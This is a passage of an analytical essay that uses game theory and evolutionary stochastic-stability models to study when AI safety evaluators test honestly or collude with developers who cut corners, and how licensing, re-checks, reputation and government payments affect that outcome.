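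Under the theorem, patient players could sustain many outcomes, including honesty and usually collusion, so it doesn't predict that they will be honest. The licensing rule leaves the collusive equilibrium in place. If the developer cuts corners in every round, a lenient evaluator earns 7 a round and passes every model, while a strict one earns 1.5 and passes four models in ten. Leniency earns the evaluator 4.7 times as much but exposes it to only 2.5 times as many visible failures, so it does better by being lenient whatever its discount factor. The developer in turn does better by cutting corners, provided it can replace an evaluator that loses its licence with another lenient one. Which equilibrium prevails can be studied with models in which players occasionally err or experiment.

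Some of the theorem's equilibria are also fragile because they depend on the exact discount factor. Cavounidis and colleagues ask which ones would survive if players knew only that they were all patient. When players see noisy public signals and have no shared randomising device, the surviving equilibria generally cannot rely on deliberate randomness, except where players repeat an equilibrium of the single round. A player that randomises must be exactly indifferent between its options, and a small change in the discount factor breaks that indifference. The licensing rule avoids this problem because, at 5% and 25%, it works for any discount factor above 0.84.

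Private signals are a more serious problem. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, Cavounidis and colleagues find that if each player's signals are private and, given everyone's actions, independent of the other players' signals, the only robust outcome is to play the single-round equilibrium in every round. If only the developer sees most of its models' failures, neither a regulator nor other clients can coordinate a response to them.

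### Collecting evidence before punishing

Withdrawing an evaluator's licence after one failure cannot support honesty if models fail 15% of the time under a strict evaluator and 25% under a lenient one, but a regulator could wait for more evidence. Suppose it reviews ten models at a time and withdraws the licence if four or more have failed. A strict evaluator then loses its licence in 5% of reviews and one that was lenient throughout loses it in 22%, a wider gap than when the regulator judges one model at a time.

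The evaluator has to be more patient, though, because it can be lenient for ten rounds before facing any consequences. Under this rule it prefers strictness to leniency throughout a review period only if δ is at least 0.985. If it has seen no more than two failures after nine models, it can also skip the tenth test without risking its licence.

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study a general version of this problem in *Test-then-Punish*. Their players agree on how often each of them will take each action. They can see the actions, but not the probabilities behind them. They cooperate until a statistical test shows that someone has departed from the agreement, and then punish permanently. One of the paper's examples is financial auditing, where auditors compare a firm's accounts with statistical expectations and sanctions follow once enough evidence accumulates. Another is anti-doping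 control, where officials look for suspicious patterns in an athlete's blood values over time. A regulator of AI evaluators would see less than these players, because it observes failures but not whether the evaluator did the test. It can still use the same logic if it knows roughly how often models fail after passing a strict test.

Capitaine and colleagues propose two tests, one of which updates a running score of the evidence after each round. A simplified version for evaluators would start the score at 1. If the chance of a visible failure in each round is 5% under a strict evaluator and 25% under a lenient one, each visible failure multiplies the score by 5, because it is five times as likely under leniency, and each round without a failure multiplies it by 0.79. The regulator withdraws the licence when the score reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a strict evaluator has at most a 5%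 chance of ever reaching that score. If a single failure were enough to lose the licence, a strict evaluator would be certain to lose it eventually.

Protecting innocent evaluators in this way slows detection. Catching a lenient evaluator takes at least 13 rounds on average with the clearer signals (5% and 25%) and at least 88 with the noisier ones (15% and 25%). Capitaine and colleagues guarantee cooperation if the discount factor δ, raised to the power of the detection time, exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.48 in the example. δ must therefore be at least 0.95 for the clearer signals, up from 0.84 without this protection, and at least 0.99 for the noisier ones. With the noisier signals, pooling makes honesty possible where the simpler rule could not, but only for an evaluator that cares a great deal about the distant future. Testing methods and AI models could change completely within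 88 releases.

The continuous test's guarantee also covers only players that deviate in the same way all the time. A player with a long clean record could start to misbehave and go unnoticed for a while, because the old evidence still counts in its favour. The other test avoids this by dividing the game into batches and judging each one afresh, as in the review of ten models above. It guards against any pattern of misbehaviour that would gain a player more than a small permitted amount, and the players' threats remain credible after almost any history of play. But each batch carries some risk of a false alarm, so wrongful punishment will eventually occur with probability one. Capitaine and colleagues conclude that the choice between the tests depends on how much the players value fairness to the innocent compared with protection against clever deviations.

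Both tests also need an honest evaluator's mistakes to be independent, since a cluster of failures from one flawed method could look like leniency.

### Collusion needs repetition too

The same theory applies to collusion. In the game, a developer that cuts corners rewards a lenient evaluator with a benefit worth 2, but no court would enforce a promise of that reward. Once the developer has its pass, it could keep the benefit and earn 10 instead of 8.

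The evaluator can respond by testing strictly from then on. The developer then does best to take care, which earns it 6 a round. Continued collusion would have earned it 8, so by breaking its promise it gives up 2 in every later round in which collusion would have lasted. Let x be the chance per round that exposure ends the collusion, leaving fines aside, and let k = δ(1 − x). The rounds given up are worth 2(k + k² + k³ + …) = 2k/(1 − k) today. The developer keeps its promise if this is at least 2, the amount it would save by breaking it. That requires

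δ(1 − x) ≥ 1/2.

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, collusion survives unless the chance of exposure is above 44% in each round. Honesty needs much more favourable conditions at the same δ, as the table showed. Collusion has an advantage because each side can usually see whether the other has kept the bargain, while the regulator has to infer leniency from accidents.

The pair's promise depends on the same two organisations meeting again. If a developer had only an even chance of returning to the same evaluator, the effective discount factor would fall to 0.45 and the promise would collapse even without any exposure. A licence's value doesn't depend on one client, because an evaluator can use it to work for any developer.

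The licence also limits collusion directly. An evaluator that moves from honest testing to full collusion raises its earnings from 2.75 to 7, a gain of 4.25. If p is 5%, the threat of losing the licence outweighs this gain only when collusion raises the chance of a visible failure to at least 30%. Collusion may well raise it that far, because the developer is also cutting corners.

Two complications make it harder for outsiders to tell from an evaluator's reports whether it is colluding. First, when the developer's promised benefit is vague, such as a larger contract next year, the evaluator may not know whether a disappointing contract reflects a broken promise or a tight budget. Green and Porter's reasoning then applies to the colluders themselves, and the evaluator would have to respond with a period of strict testing even if the developer had acted in good faith. A regulator therefore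 could not conclude from a run of strict reports that the collusion was over. Second, leniency may continue after the developer stops paying. Where the licensing rule is too weak to support honest testing, the evaluator's threat to become strict isn't credible, and it will keep skipping tests just to save their cost.

### The economics of captured supervisors

Researchers who model captured supervisors usually assume that both sides will honour a corrupt bargain, and ask how the deceived party should respond. Tirole began this line of research in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that he published in revised form in 1986. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker whose productivity the owner can't see. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of that productivity and can hide it but not forge it, so the worker may pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent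 this, the owner must pay the supervisor at least as much for revealing the proof as the worker would pay to conceal it. Such rewards are expensive, so the threat of collusion reduces both the effort put into supervision and the information that reaches the owner.

In the testing game, a pass is worth 10 to a developer. An evaluator that has found a fault could therefore demand up to 10 for hiding it, and a regulator relying on rewards alone would have to offer as much for each fault reported. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) points out another drawback of such rewards in Tirole's model. The supervisor dislikes risk, and a reward that depends on what it happens to find makes its income uncertain, so the owner has to balance preventing collusion against shielding the supervisor from risk.

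The assumption about proof also matters. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment as an example of soft. The log of a model writing a working attack is fairly hard evidence. An overall judgment of whether a company's safeguards are adequate is soft, so an evaluator paid for bad news could exaggerate their flaws.

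Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, apply the idea to auditing. Shareholders use an auditor's reports to set the pay and penalties of a manager who knows more than they do. The audit is imperfect, which gives the auditor and the manager room to collude. Kofman and Lawarree find that shareholders should not threaten the manager with the largest possible penalty, even if there is no limit on penalties, audits are free and nobody minds risk. A larger penalty raises the bribe that the manager is willing to pay, so it becomes more expensive to keep the auditor honest. Suppose passing a safety test is worth 10 to a developer. If a regulator also fined developers 10 for every failed test, turning a fail into a pass would be worth 20, and developers could offer evaluators twice as much for it.

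Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. AI evaluators fit neither description neatly, because they are costly outsiders who may also depend on the developer. The closest equivalent to the model's incorruptible auditor would be a public institute that charges no fee.

A regulator may not know which evaluators are open to bribes. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) assumes that some auditors are honest by nature, others are not, and nobody can tell them apart. To deter collusion, the principal (the party that relies on the audit) has to reward all of them for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. If one evaluator in five is corruptible and keeping an evaluator honest takes a reward of 2, the principal pays 10 for each act of collusion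 it prevents. If collusion does less harm than that, the principal is better off tolerating some of it. The harm is presumably much larger for dangerous AI models, which makes this argument for tolerance less persuasive.

In most of these models, the supervisor looks for evidence and then hides it, whereas the lenient evaluator in the testing game never looks. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model by letting the worker pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Safety tests of frontier AI models are expensive and often inconclusive, so a regulator probably can't ignore them.

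### When reputation disciplines a certifier

Reputation can take the place of a licence, because an evaluator that loses its customers' trust after a visible failure also loses future income, even if no regulator acts. Economists who have studied this mechanism in markets for certificates and credit ratings find that it works only under certain conditions.

Strausz (2005), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, considers a certifier that tests products whose quality buyers can't judge. A producer may offer it a bribe for an undeserved certificate. If the certifier accepts and buyers find out, they stop trusting it, so it refuses only if it expects to earn more from staying honest. Strausz shows that the price of honest certification has to be high, and may have to exceed what a monopolist would charge if bribery were impossible. A certifier with many clients has more reason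 to stay honest, because accepting a bribe from one of them puts all of its future business at risk, so honest certification tends towards a natural monopoly.

The testing game produces a similar minimum price. An honest evaluator spends 2.25 per round on testing and lost business. In a competitive market its fee might fall to about that level, leaving it no future profit to lose. At 5% and 25%, with δ at 0.9, the fee has to be at least 4.06 to keep it honest. At 15% and 25%, the minimum is 8.13, well above the 5 that developers pay in the example. Competition that drives fees down to cost would therefore remove the incentive to be honest, even if no one made a corrupt offer.

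Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, examine the claim that concern for their reputation keeps credit rating agencies honest. In their model, investors don't know whether an agency is committed to honesty or opportunistic, so they judge it by how the products it has rated turn out. An opportunistic agency gives honest ratings as long as its reputation is worth more than the fees it could earn by inflating them. Mathis and colleagues find that reputation is enough to keep the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough.

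Other income can have the same effect in the testing game. At 15% and 25%, an evaluator with δ at 0.9 would stay honest if it also earned at least 3.13 a round from other work that it would lose along with its licence. That is slightly more than half of its total profit. Income the evaluator would keep after a scandal doesn't add to the incentive, because leniency doesn't put that income at risk.

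The result for highly reputed agencies suggests that a good reputation is not proof of current honesty. That result depends on investors eventually learning how a product turned out. Bond defaults are public, but a dangerous capability may go unnoticed for years, and an evaluator that missed it would keep its reputation in the meantime.

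## What does long-run stochastic stability add?

If every firm in the illustrative game always chooses its best reply, the industry stays in whichever equilibrium it starts in, honest or collusive. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which one will prevail.

Foster and Young proposed a solution in 1990. They let small random disturbances push a group of players between equilibria, and asked where the group spends its time over the very long run. Two later papers developed the idea. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) analyzes a finite group of players who shift towards strategies that are currently doing well, while "mutations" disturb them in every period. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose the best reply to an incomplete record of past play, and occasionally make mistakes.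 When mistakes are very unlikely, the players typically spend almost all their time in one equilibrium, wherever they started. That equilibrium is stochastically stable, meaning that its long-run share of the time does not shrink to zero as mistakes become very rare.

These mutations and mistakes are behavioural noise. Test noise enters the calculation only through the firms' average payoffs.

### Counting mistakes in the testing game

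Suppose an industry has 20 developers and 20 evaluators, and every developer deals with every evaluator equally often. In each revision, the developers first look at how many evaluators are strict, and each adopts the policy that would earn it more against that mix. The evaluators then look at how many developers cut corners and do the same. Each time a firm chooses, there is a small chance that it adopts the less profitable policy instead.

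The industry is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The state is the number of developers cutting corners and the number of strict evaluators, which gives 441 possible combinations. If firms never make mistakes, the chain always settles into full honesty or full collusion. Mistakes let it eventually move from any state to any other, so in the long run the share of time it spends in each state no longer depends on where it began.

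Those shares depend on how many mistakes it takes to move the industry out of each equilibrium. If a share x of developers cuts corners, a strict evaluator earns 2.75 − 1.25x on average and a lenient one earns 2 + 2x. Lenient evaluators earn more once x is above 0.75/3.25, or 23%, which takes at least 5 of 20 developers. If a share y of evaluators is strict, a careful developer earns 7 − y and one that cuts corners earns 8 − 4y. Careful developers earn more once y is above one third, which takes at least 7 of 20 evaluators.

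If everyone is honest and five developers cut corners by mistake in the same revision, leniency becomes every evaluator's best reply. Facing lenient evaluators, all the developers cut corners at their next turn, and the industry is colluding. The industry could also leave honesty if 14 evaluators became lenient by mistake, but that is far less likely. The easiest way out of collusion is for seven evaluators to test strictly by mistake, which makes care every developer's best reply. The other way out requires 16 developers to take care by mistake.

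Leaving honesty therefore takes five mistakes, and leaving collusion takes seven. If each mistake has a small probability ε, the chance of leaving honesty is roughly proportional to ε⁵ and the chance of leaving collusion to ε⁷. If mistakes become ten times rarer, leaving honesty becomes about 100,000 times rarer and leaving collusion about 10 million times rarer. As ε shrinks, the industry spends a growing share of its time colluding, and only collusion is stochastically stable. Even at a 5% mistake rate, the industry would collude about 99% of the time.

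An older criterion, risk dominance, gives the same answer. In a game with two equilibria, the risk-dominant one has the larger product of the two sides' losses from deviating alone. In the honest equilibrium, a developer that deviates loses 2 and an evaluator loses 0.75, for a product of 1.5. In the collusive equilibrium, the losses are 1 and 2.5, for a product of 2.5. The collusive equilibrium is risk-dominant because an evaluator loses much more by being strict in a colluding industry than by being lenient in an honest one, and this outweighs the developers' stronger incentive to stay honest.

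Both sides also earn more from collusion, but the method selects an equilibrium based only on the losses from deviating, so players can get stuck in one that they all like less. A regulation could therefore make honesty the long-run outcome without making it more profitable than collusion.

### The tree method and Ellison's shortcut

With two equilibria, comparing two numbers is enough. With more, an industry might leave one equilibrium easily but only for another that it also leaves easily, and we have to consider all the routes together. Young's method does this in four steps:

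1. Find the states, or cycles of states, in which the process can settle when nobody makes mistakes.
2. For every ordered pair of them, count the smallest number of mistakes needed to get from one to the other.
3. Take each one in turn as a "root". Draw arrows from the others so that each has one outgoing arrow and all paths lead to the root. This is a tree, and its cost is the total number of mistakes along its arrows.
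4. Find the cheapest tree for every root. The root with the lowest total is stochastically stable, and if several tie, they all are.

In the testing game, the only tree rooted at collusion is the arrow from honesty to collusion, which has a resistance of 5. Collusion is stochastically stable because this is lower than the resistance of the only tree rooted at honesty, which is 7.

Suppose the industry could also settle into a halfway state, in which evaluators run a cheap but genuine test and developers fix only what it finds. The counts for moving directly between honesty and collusion stay the same, and the counts for moves into and out of the halfway state are invented.

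| From | To collusion | To halfway | To honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | – | 3 | 7 |
| Halfway | 3 | – | 4 |
| Honesty | 5 | 5 | – |

The tree rooted at honesty with the fewest mistakes runs from collusion to halfway and from halfway to honesty, and it takes 3 + 4 = 7 mistakes. The trees rooted at collusion and at halfway each take at least 8. Honesty is now stochastically stable, although moving directly between honesty and collusion takes as many mistakes as before.

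The number of trees grows quickly as states are added, but *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) gives a shortcut that also bounds how long change takes. *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003) sets it out. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which play returns to it without further mistakes. The radius is the smallest number of mistakes needed to escape the basin. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the equilibrium from the least favourable starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is harder to leave than to reach, and the industry will spend most of its time there.

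Collusion in the two-state game passes the radius-coradius test because its radius of 7 exceeds its coradius of 5. In the three-state example, honesty has a radius of 5 and a coradius of 7, so it fails the test even though the tree method selects it. Ellison's modified coradius corrects for this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate state. The path from collusion to honesty has a resistance of 7 and goes through the halfway state, whose radius is 3, so the modified coradius is 4. Honesty's radius of 5 exceeds this, so it passes the modified test.

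The subtraction makes sense because the mistakes don't all have to happen at once. An industry leaves collusion for the halfway state with a probability of about ε³ per revision, and can then stay there for a long time. When it leaves, it usually falls back into collusion, which takes three mistakes, but sometimes it moves on to honesty, which takes four. The odds of moving on are therefore about ε to one. Multiplying ε³ by ε gives ε⁴, so the expected wait grows like (1/ε)⁴, compared with (1/ε)⁷ if all seven mistakes had to happen at once. Ellison concludes that evolution is faster when it can proceed through a series of small steps between intermediate steady states.

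Passing Ellison's shortcut test is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to be selected, and sometimes no equilibrium passes. *A ‘Dual’-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* explains why, and uses the mathematics of optimal trees to identify the stochastically stable states in some cases where the test fails.

### More re-checks and better tests

A small change in the rules can change which equilibrium is stochastically stable. Suppose the regulator raises the chance of a re-check, which carries a fine of 10, from 30% to 35%. Leniency then earns the evaluator 0.5 less, whatever the developer does. An evaluator in an honest industry loses 1.25 by becoming lenient, up from 0.75, and one in a colluding industry loses 2 by becoming strict, down from 2.5. Leniency is the evaluator's better choice only if more than 38% of developers cut corners, which means at least 8 out of 20.

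Leaving honesty therefore takes eight mistakes, while leaving collusion still takes seven, so honesty is now stochastically stable. Comparing the products of the losses also favors honesty, by 2.5 to 2. Both equilibria exist before and after the change. In a large industry, where rounding to whole firms doesn't matter, the stochastically stable equilibrium switches from collusion to honesty when the chance of a re-check passes one third. The honest equilibrium exists whenever that chance is above 22.5%, and the collusive one exists until it reaches 55%.

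Test noise matters too. Keep the false-alarm rate at 10% and let d be the detection rate. A developer that cuts corners in an honest industry loses 10d − 4, so the honest equilibrium still needs a d above 0.4. It is selected only if the product of the losses there is larger than in the collusive equilibrium. With 30% re-checks, this means

0.75(10d − 4) > 1 + 2.5d,

which holds only if d is above 0.8. The table gives the corresponding figures for other re-check rates, again ignoring rounding.

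| Chance of a re-check | Detection rate needed for honesty to exist | Detection rate needed for honesty to be selected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 | none is high enough |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

With 30% re-checks, the game's 60% detection rate is high enough for honest testing to persist once it is established, but too low for it to prevail in the long run. With 35% re-checks, the same detection rate is high enough for both. A regulator could get the same result by keeping re-checks at 30% and raising the detection rate above 80%, but it would struggle to confirm the improvement while real detection rates are unknown.

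With 25% re-checks, even a test that caught every unsafe model wouldn't make honesty the long-run outcome. Better detection deters developers from cutting corners, but when developers cut corners anyway, it also makes a strict evaluator fail more of their models and lose more of their business. At 25%, the evaluator's incentive to stay honest is so weak that this loss of business keeps collusion favored in the long run, however good the test is.

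False alarms weaken both sides' reasons for honesty. With a 35% re-check rate and a 60% detection rate, raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to just over 13% returns the advantage to collusion. An evaluator that improves detection by failing more models of every kind could therefore make honest testing less secure.

### How long is the long run?

These results describe averages over a very long time. The binomial distribution gives the chance that enough firms on one side err in the same revision. The table shows the average number of revisions this takes.

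| Mistake rate | At least 5 of 20 | At least 7 of 20 | At least 8 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 730,000 | 1.4 billion | 88 billion |
| 5% | 390 | 29,000 | 350,000 |
| 10% | 23 | 420 | 2,400 |

With a 5% mistake rate and 30% re-checks, an honest industry lasts about 390 revisions and a colluding one about 29,000. If firms reconsider their testing policies every three months, that is 97 years and more than 7,000 years. With 35% re-checks, honesty would last nearly 90,000 years. But an industry that was already colluding when the regulator raised the rate from 30% to 35% would still take more than 7,000 years to become honest.

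Norman notes that Ellison had raised this problem in 1993. The method's predictions are sharpest when mistakes are extremely rare, but that is also when the industry takes longest to reach the predicted state. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, respond by asking which outcome has the largest long-run share at a fixed, nonzero mistake rate. At a 10% mistake rate, the industry would still spend about 95% of the time in collusion with a 30% re-check rate, and about 85% in honesty with a 35% re-check rate. The same equilibria predominate as when mistakes are extremely rare, but by a smaller margin, and the industry reaches them much sooner.

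For an industry as young as AI evaluation, the starting point probably matters more than the long run, and the thresholds are still useful there. If evaluators are setting their policies for the first time, the outcome in the game depends mainly on whether more than 23% of developers are cutting corners. Raising re-checks from 30% to 35% lifts that limit to 38%, which immediately makes the industry more likely to settle into honesty.

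The frontier of AI also has far fewer than 20 developers. With four developers and four evaluators, one developer cutting corners is 25% of its side, just enough to make the evaluators lenient. At a 5% mistake rate, this would happen about once in five revisions, or every 16 months if firms revise quarterly. Leaving collusion would take two strict evaluators, which would happen about once in 71 revisions, or every 18 years. A small industry would therefore reach its long-run pattern much sooner than a large one. But the five-point increase in re-checks, to 35%, that selects honesty with 20 firms on each side would not do so with four, because two mistakes would be enough to leave either equilibrium and the industry would spend about half its time in each.

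Something similar could happen in a larger industry made up of small clusters. If each evaluator deals with only a few developers, one lapse can tip a cluster, and the change can spread from there without five developers having to err at the same time. Ellison's finding about small steps applies to such cases, whichever direction the change takes.

### Mistakes that depend on the situation

So far every firm has erred at the same rate in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, prove that if mistake rates can differ between states, any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes is also the long-run outcome of a process with suitably chosen small mistake rates. The theorem holds for almost any account of how mistakes affect play. Which equilibrium rare mistakes select therefore depends on how the theorist assumes mistake rates vary between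 states.

The example is a game with two strategies. Everyone earns 8 if all the players choose the first strategy and 6 if all choose the second. If one player chooses the first and the other chooses the second, the first player gets nothing and the other gets 4. The second strategy becomes the best reply once about 40% of players adopt it, so it takes fewer mistakes to move everyone from the first strategy to the second than to move them back. With equal mistake rates, the players end up choosing the second strategy most of the time and earning 6 instead of 8.

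Bergin and Lipman point out that players earning the highest payoff, 8, have little reason to experiment, while those earning 6 have a good reason. Suppose players who earn 6 make mistakes at rate ε, and those who earn 8 at rate ε raised to the power a. In a large group, the prediction reverses in favor of the better equilibrium once a is above 1.5. That equilibrium has a smaller basin of attraction, but the mistakes that lead out of it are less likely.

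In the testing game with 30% re-checks, it takes five mistakes to leave honesty and seven to leave collusion. If firms err with probability ε while colluding and ε to the power a while honest, honesty is the stochastically stable outcome when a is above 1.4 (5a > 7). At a 5% mistake rate in collusion and a = 1.5, honest firms would err about 1.1% of the time, and the industry would be honest about 93% of the time instead of about 1%.

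But honest firms have no obvious reason to be so much steadier. Both sides earn more by colluding, so if firms experiment less when they are doing well, they should experiment less in the collusive equilibrium. This would reinforce collusion where the method already selects it, and it could undo the effect of raising re-checks to 35%. At that rate, it takes only one more mistake to leave the honest equilibrium than the collusive one (eight rather than seven). If honest firms erred 5% of the time and colluding firms less than about 3.4%, collusion would again prevail most of the time. A public scandal might have the opposite effect by making colluding evaluators reconsider.

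Bergin and Lipman also show that differences in mistake rates between states don't change which states are stochastically stable if the rates are fixed multiples of one another and shrink together. An industry in which honest firms always err 40% as often as colluding ones would still end up colluding, provided mistakes were rare enough. But at realistic rates, such as 5% when firms collude and slightly below 2% when they are honest, the industry would spend more than half its time being honest.

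Several economists have replied by explaining where mistakes come from. Norman lists models by Myatt and Wallace, van Damme and Weibull, and others that, under certain conditions, again select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games. According to Norman, Blume provides the most general analysis, finding that the familiar results still hold for a large class of noise that satisfies a symmetry condition.

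It is natural to assume that firms make a mistake less often the more they lose by it, so suppose the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the firm's loss. We then compare escape routes by the total loss from their mistakes instead of the number of mistakes. With 30% re-checks, the smallest total loss that leads out of honesty is 10 (five developers losing 2 each), and the smallest that leads out of collusion is 16 (16 developers losing 1 each), so collusion is still harder to leave. With 35% re-checks, the totals are 16 for leaving honesty and 13 for leaving collusion, so honesty is still harder to leave. In this game, then, this plausible account of mistakes doesn't change which equilibrium is selected at either rate. Laboratory experiments can shed some light on whether real firms make mistakes this way.

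Bergin and Lipman also mention the possibility, which Blume studied in 1995, that players experiment less in a state the more often they have been in it. The early periods can then determine the outcome permanently. An evaluation industry might behave like this as contracts, staff and habits settle around one way of working. Its first few years would then matter more than any long-run calculation.

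### Deliberate change and foresight

Organisations also change course on purpose, sometimes together. Newton's *Coalitional stochastic stability* extends Young's approach to coalitions, groups of players that can coordinate a change. Coordination favours the outcome that the coalition's members prefer, which in the testing game is collusion. If a developer and an evaluator deal mainly with each other, they can move together from honesty to collusion without any accident happening first, and gain 2 and 1.25 a round respectively.

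Raising the re-check rate to 35% doesn't prevent this. Honesty becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium, but the evaluator still earns 3.5 from collusion and 2.75 from honesty. The evaluator prefers the honest equilibrium only when the re-check rate exceeds 42.5%, and the developer could raise this threshold somewhat by offering it a larger benefit. A rate just above one-third is therefore enough for long-run selection to favor honesty when deviations are rare mistakes, but a regulator worried about explicit deals would need a rate well above that.

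Foresight has a similar effect, but the firms in the model respond only to what others are doing now. In an industry of 20 developers with 30% re-checks, five of them might realise that if they all cut corners, the evaluators would become lenient. Each would lose 2 in every round until that happened and gain 2 in every round afterwards. If the evaluators responded after one round, the plan would benefit any of the five with a discount factor above one half. They would have to trust one another, since each would rather let others bear the early loss. In an industry of four developers, one patient company could do this alone.

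Evaluators could coordinate in the opposite direction, but they would have little financial reason to do so. If seven evaluators agreed to become strict, each one's earnings would fall from 4 to 1.5, then recover only to 2.75 once the developers responded by taking care. Any such agreement would have to rest on professional duty, outside pressure or concerns that the payoff table leaves out.

A few evaluators that never become lenient would make collusion much less durable. Suppose three of the 20 are public institutes that have no fee to lose and always test strictly. Leaving collusion would then take mistakes by four of the other 17, while leaving honesty would still take mistakes by five developers, so honesty would become stochastically stable even with 30% re-checks. At a 5% mistake rate, collusion would last about 110 revisions instead of 29,000. With seven such institutes, care would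 always be the developers' best reply, and the collusive equilibrium would disappear. These results depend on developers dealing with all evaluators equally often. If developers could avoid the institutes, much of the effect would be lost.

### When the payoffs change first

Payoffs in a real industry are unlikely to stay fixed for 390 revisions, let alone 29,000, because models become more capable, testing costs change, and governments rewrite their rules. Such a change in payoffs can move the industry at once, while a run of coincident mistakes may never happen.

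If testing became more expensive as models grew more complicated, the honest equilibrium could disappear. With 30% re-checks, an evaluator in an honest industry gains 0.75 by staying strict, so the equilibrium would be lost if the cost of a strict test rose from 2 to more than 2.75. All the evaluators would become lenient at their next turn, and the developers would then cut corners. Higher stakes for developers could help. If a pass were worth 20 instead of 10 and nothing else changed, a developer that cut corners in an honest industry would lose 7 instead of 2. Three strict evaluators out of 20 would then be enough to make developers careful, and honesty would be stochastically stable with 30% re-checks. However, a developer with more at stake might also threaten to take away more business, which would weaken the evaluator's incentive to stay strict.

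Regulators can use the same mechanism by temporarily raising the chance of a re-check above 55%. This removes the collusive equilibrium, because evaluators then do better by being strict even if every developer cuts corners. The evaluators would become strict at their next turn and the developers would stop cutting corners in response, so a colluding industry would become honest within two revisions. The regulator could then lower the re-check rate, because honesty is still an equilibrium at 35% or even 30%. With a 5% mistake rate, honesty would last about 350,000 revisions on average at a 35% re-check rate but only about 390 at 30%. A coordinated return to collusion could end it sooner in either case.

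## What do evolutionary models of AI companies and regulators predict?

In the illustrative game, a developer's payoff doesn't depend on its rivals, and the regulator can only re-check evaluators' work and fine them. In practice, developers race one another, and a government could also pay evaluators for good work. Bova and colleagues include both in *Both Eyes Open* (preprint 2023, journal version 2024). They find that paying evaluators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch barely improves safety. Paying every evaluator, but withdrawing the payment from any that misses an unsafe developer, improves safety much more.

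### A race with an evaluator in it

Han and colleagues built the underlying race model in 2020. Two developers compete to bring a new AI capability to market, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A developer that skips safety work moves s times as fast, but it may cause a disaster and lose what it has gained. If p is the chance of avoiding a disaster, two developers that both skip safety work earn p × s times as much as two careful ones, ignoring the small cost of that work. The pair therefore does better by being careful when p is below 1/s. But skipping safety work also lets a developer beat a careful rival, so developers that imitate one another become careful only when p is below 1/(3s).

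Suppose skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Caution is then better for developers as a group when the risk of disaster is above 33%, but they adopt it unprompted only when the risk is above 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range in between the "dilemma zone". (They print both inequalities the other way round, apparently by mistake, since their own examples fit only this version.)

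The extended model also includes evaluators. A high-quality evaluator spends 1 more than a low-quality one and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, while a low-quality evaluator never catches one. A caught developer must slow to half the speed of a careful developer, but it may still win.

In the main example, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time, care costs 1 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If a developer's rival skips safety and the evaluator is low-quality, the developer earns −1 if it is careful, because it loses the race, and 30 on average if it skips safety too. With a high-quality evaluator and the same rival, it earns 39 if it is careful and 25 if it isn't. Being careful is then also the better choice against a careful rival, so the evaluator's quality determines how developers behave.

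Developers see the evaluator's quality before choosing whether to take care, so a developer can be always safe, always unsafe, or "conditionally safe", meaning safe only when the evaluator is high-quality.

### Paying for catches or withdrawing pay for misses

The government in the model wants to pay for quality but can't tell high-quality evaluators from low-quality ones. Paying every evaluator the same amount wouldn't help, because low quality would still be cheaper. The government therefore has to tie the payment to something it can observe.

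One option, called "Adversarial Incentives" in the journal version, is a bounty for each unsafe developer caught. The other, "Vigilant Incentives", is a payment that every evaluator receives but must return if the government learns that it missed an unsafe developer.

Suppose the bounty and the withdrawable payment are each worth 1.2, high quality costs the evaluator 1, and developers are conditionally safe. With a high-quality evaluator, developers all act safely, so it has nobody to catch. It earns −1 under the bounty, which it never collects, and 0.2 under the withdrawable payment, which it keeps. A low-quality evaluator faces unsafe developers and misses them all, so it collects no bounty, loses the withdrawable payment, and earns 0 under either scheme. High quality is therefore more profitable than low quality only under the withdrawable payment.

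More generally, let r_h and r_l be what high- and low-quality evaluators earn without government money, g the payment, and p_l the chance that a low-quality evaluator catches an unsafe developer. Against conditionally safe developers, a high-quality evaluator earns r_h + g. A low-quality one keeps its payment with probability p_l², so it earns r_l + g·p_l². (The square makes sense if the evaluator has to catch both developers in a race.) High quality pays if

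r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l²,

which rearranges to

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²).

If r_h is −1 and both r_l and p_l are 0, any payment above 1 is enough. A payment of 1.2 still works as long as low-quality evaluators catch fewer than 41% of unsafe developers. In a footnote to the preprint, Bova and colleagues point out that the government can use this cut-off deliberately, since paying for better evaluators may not be worthwhile if cheap ones already catch enough unsafe developers.

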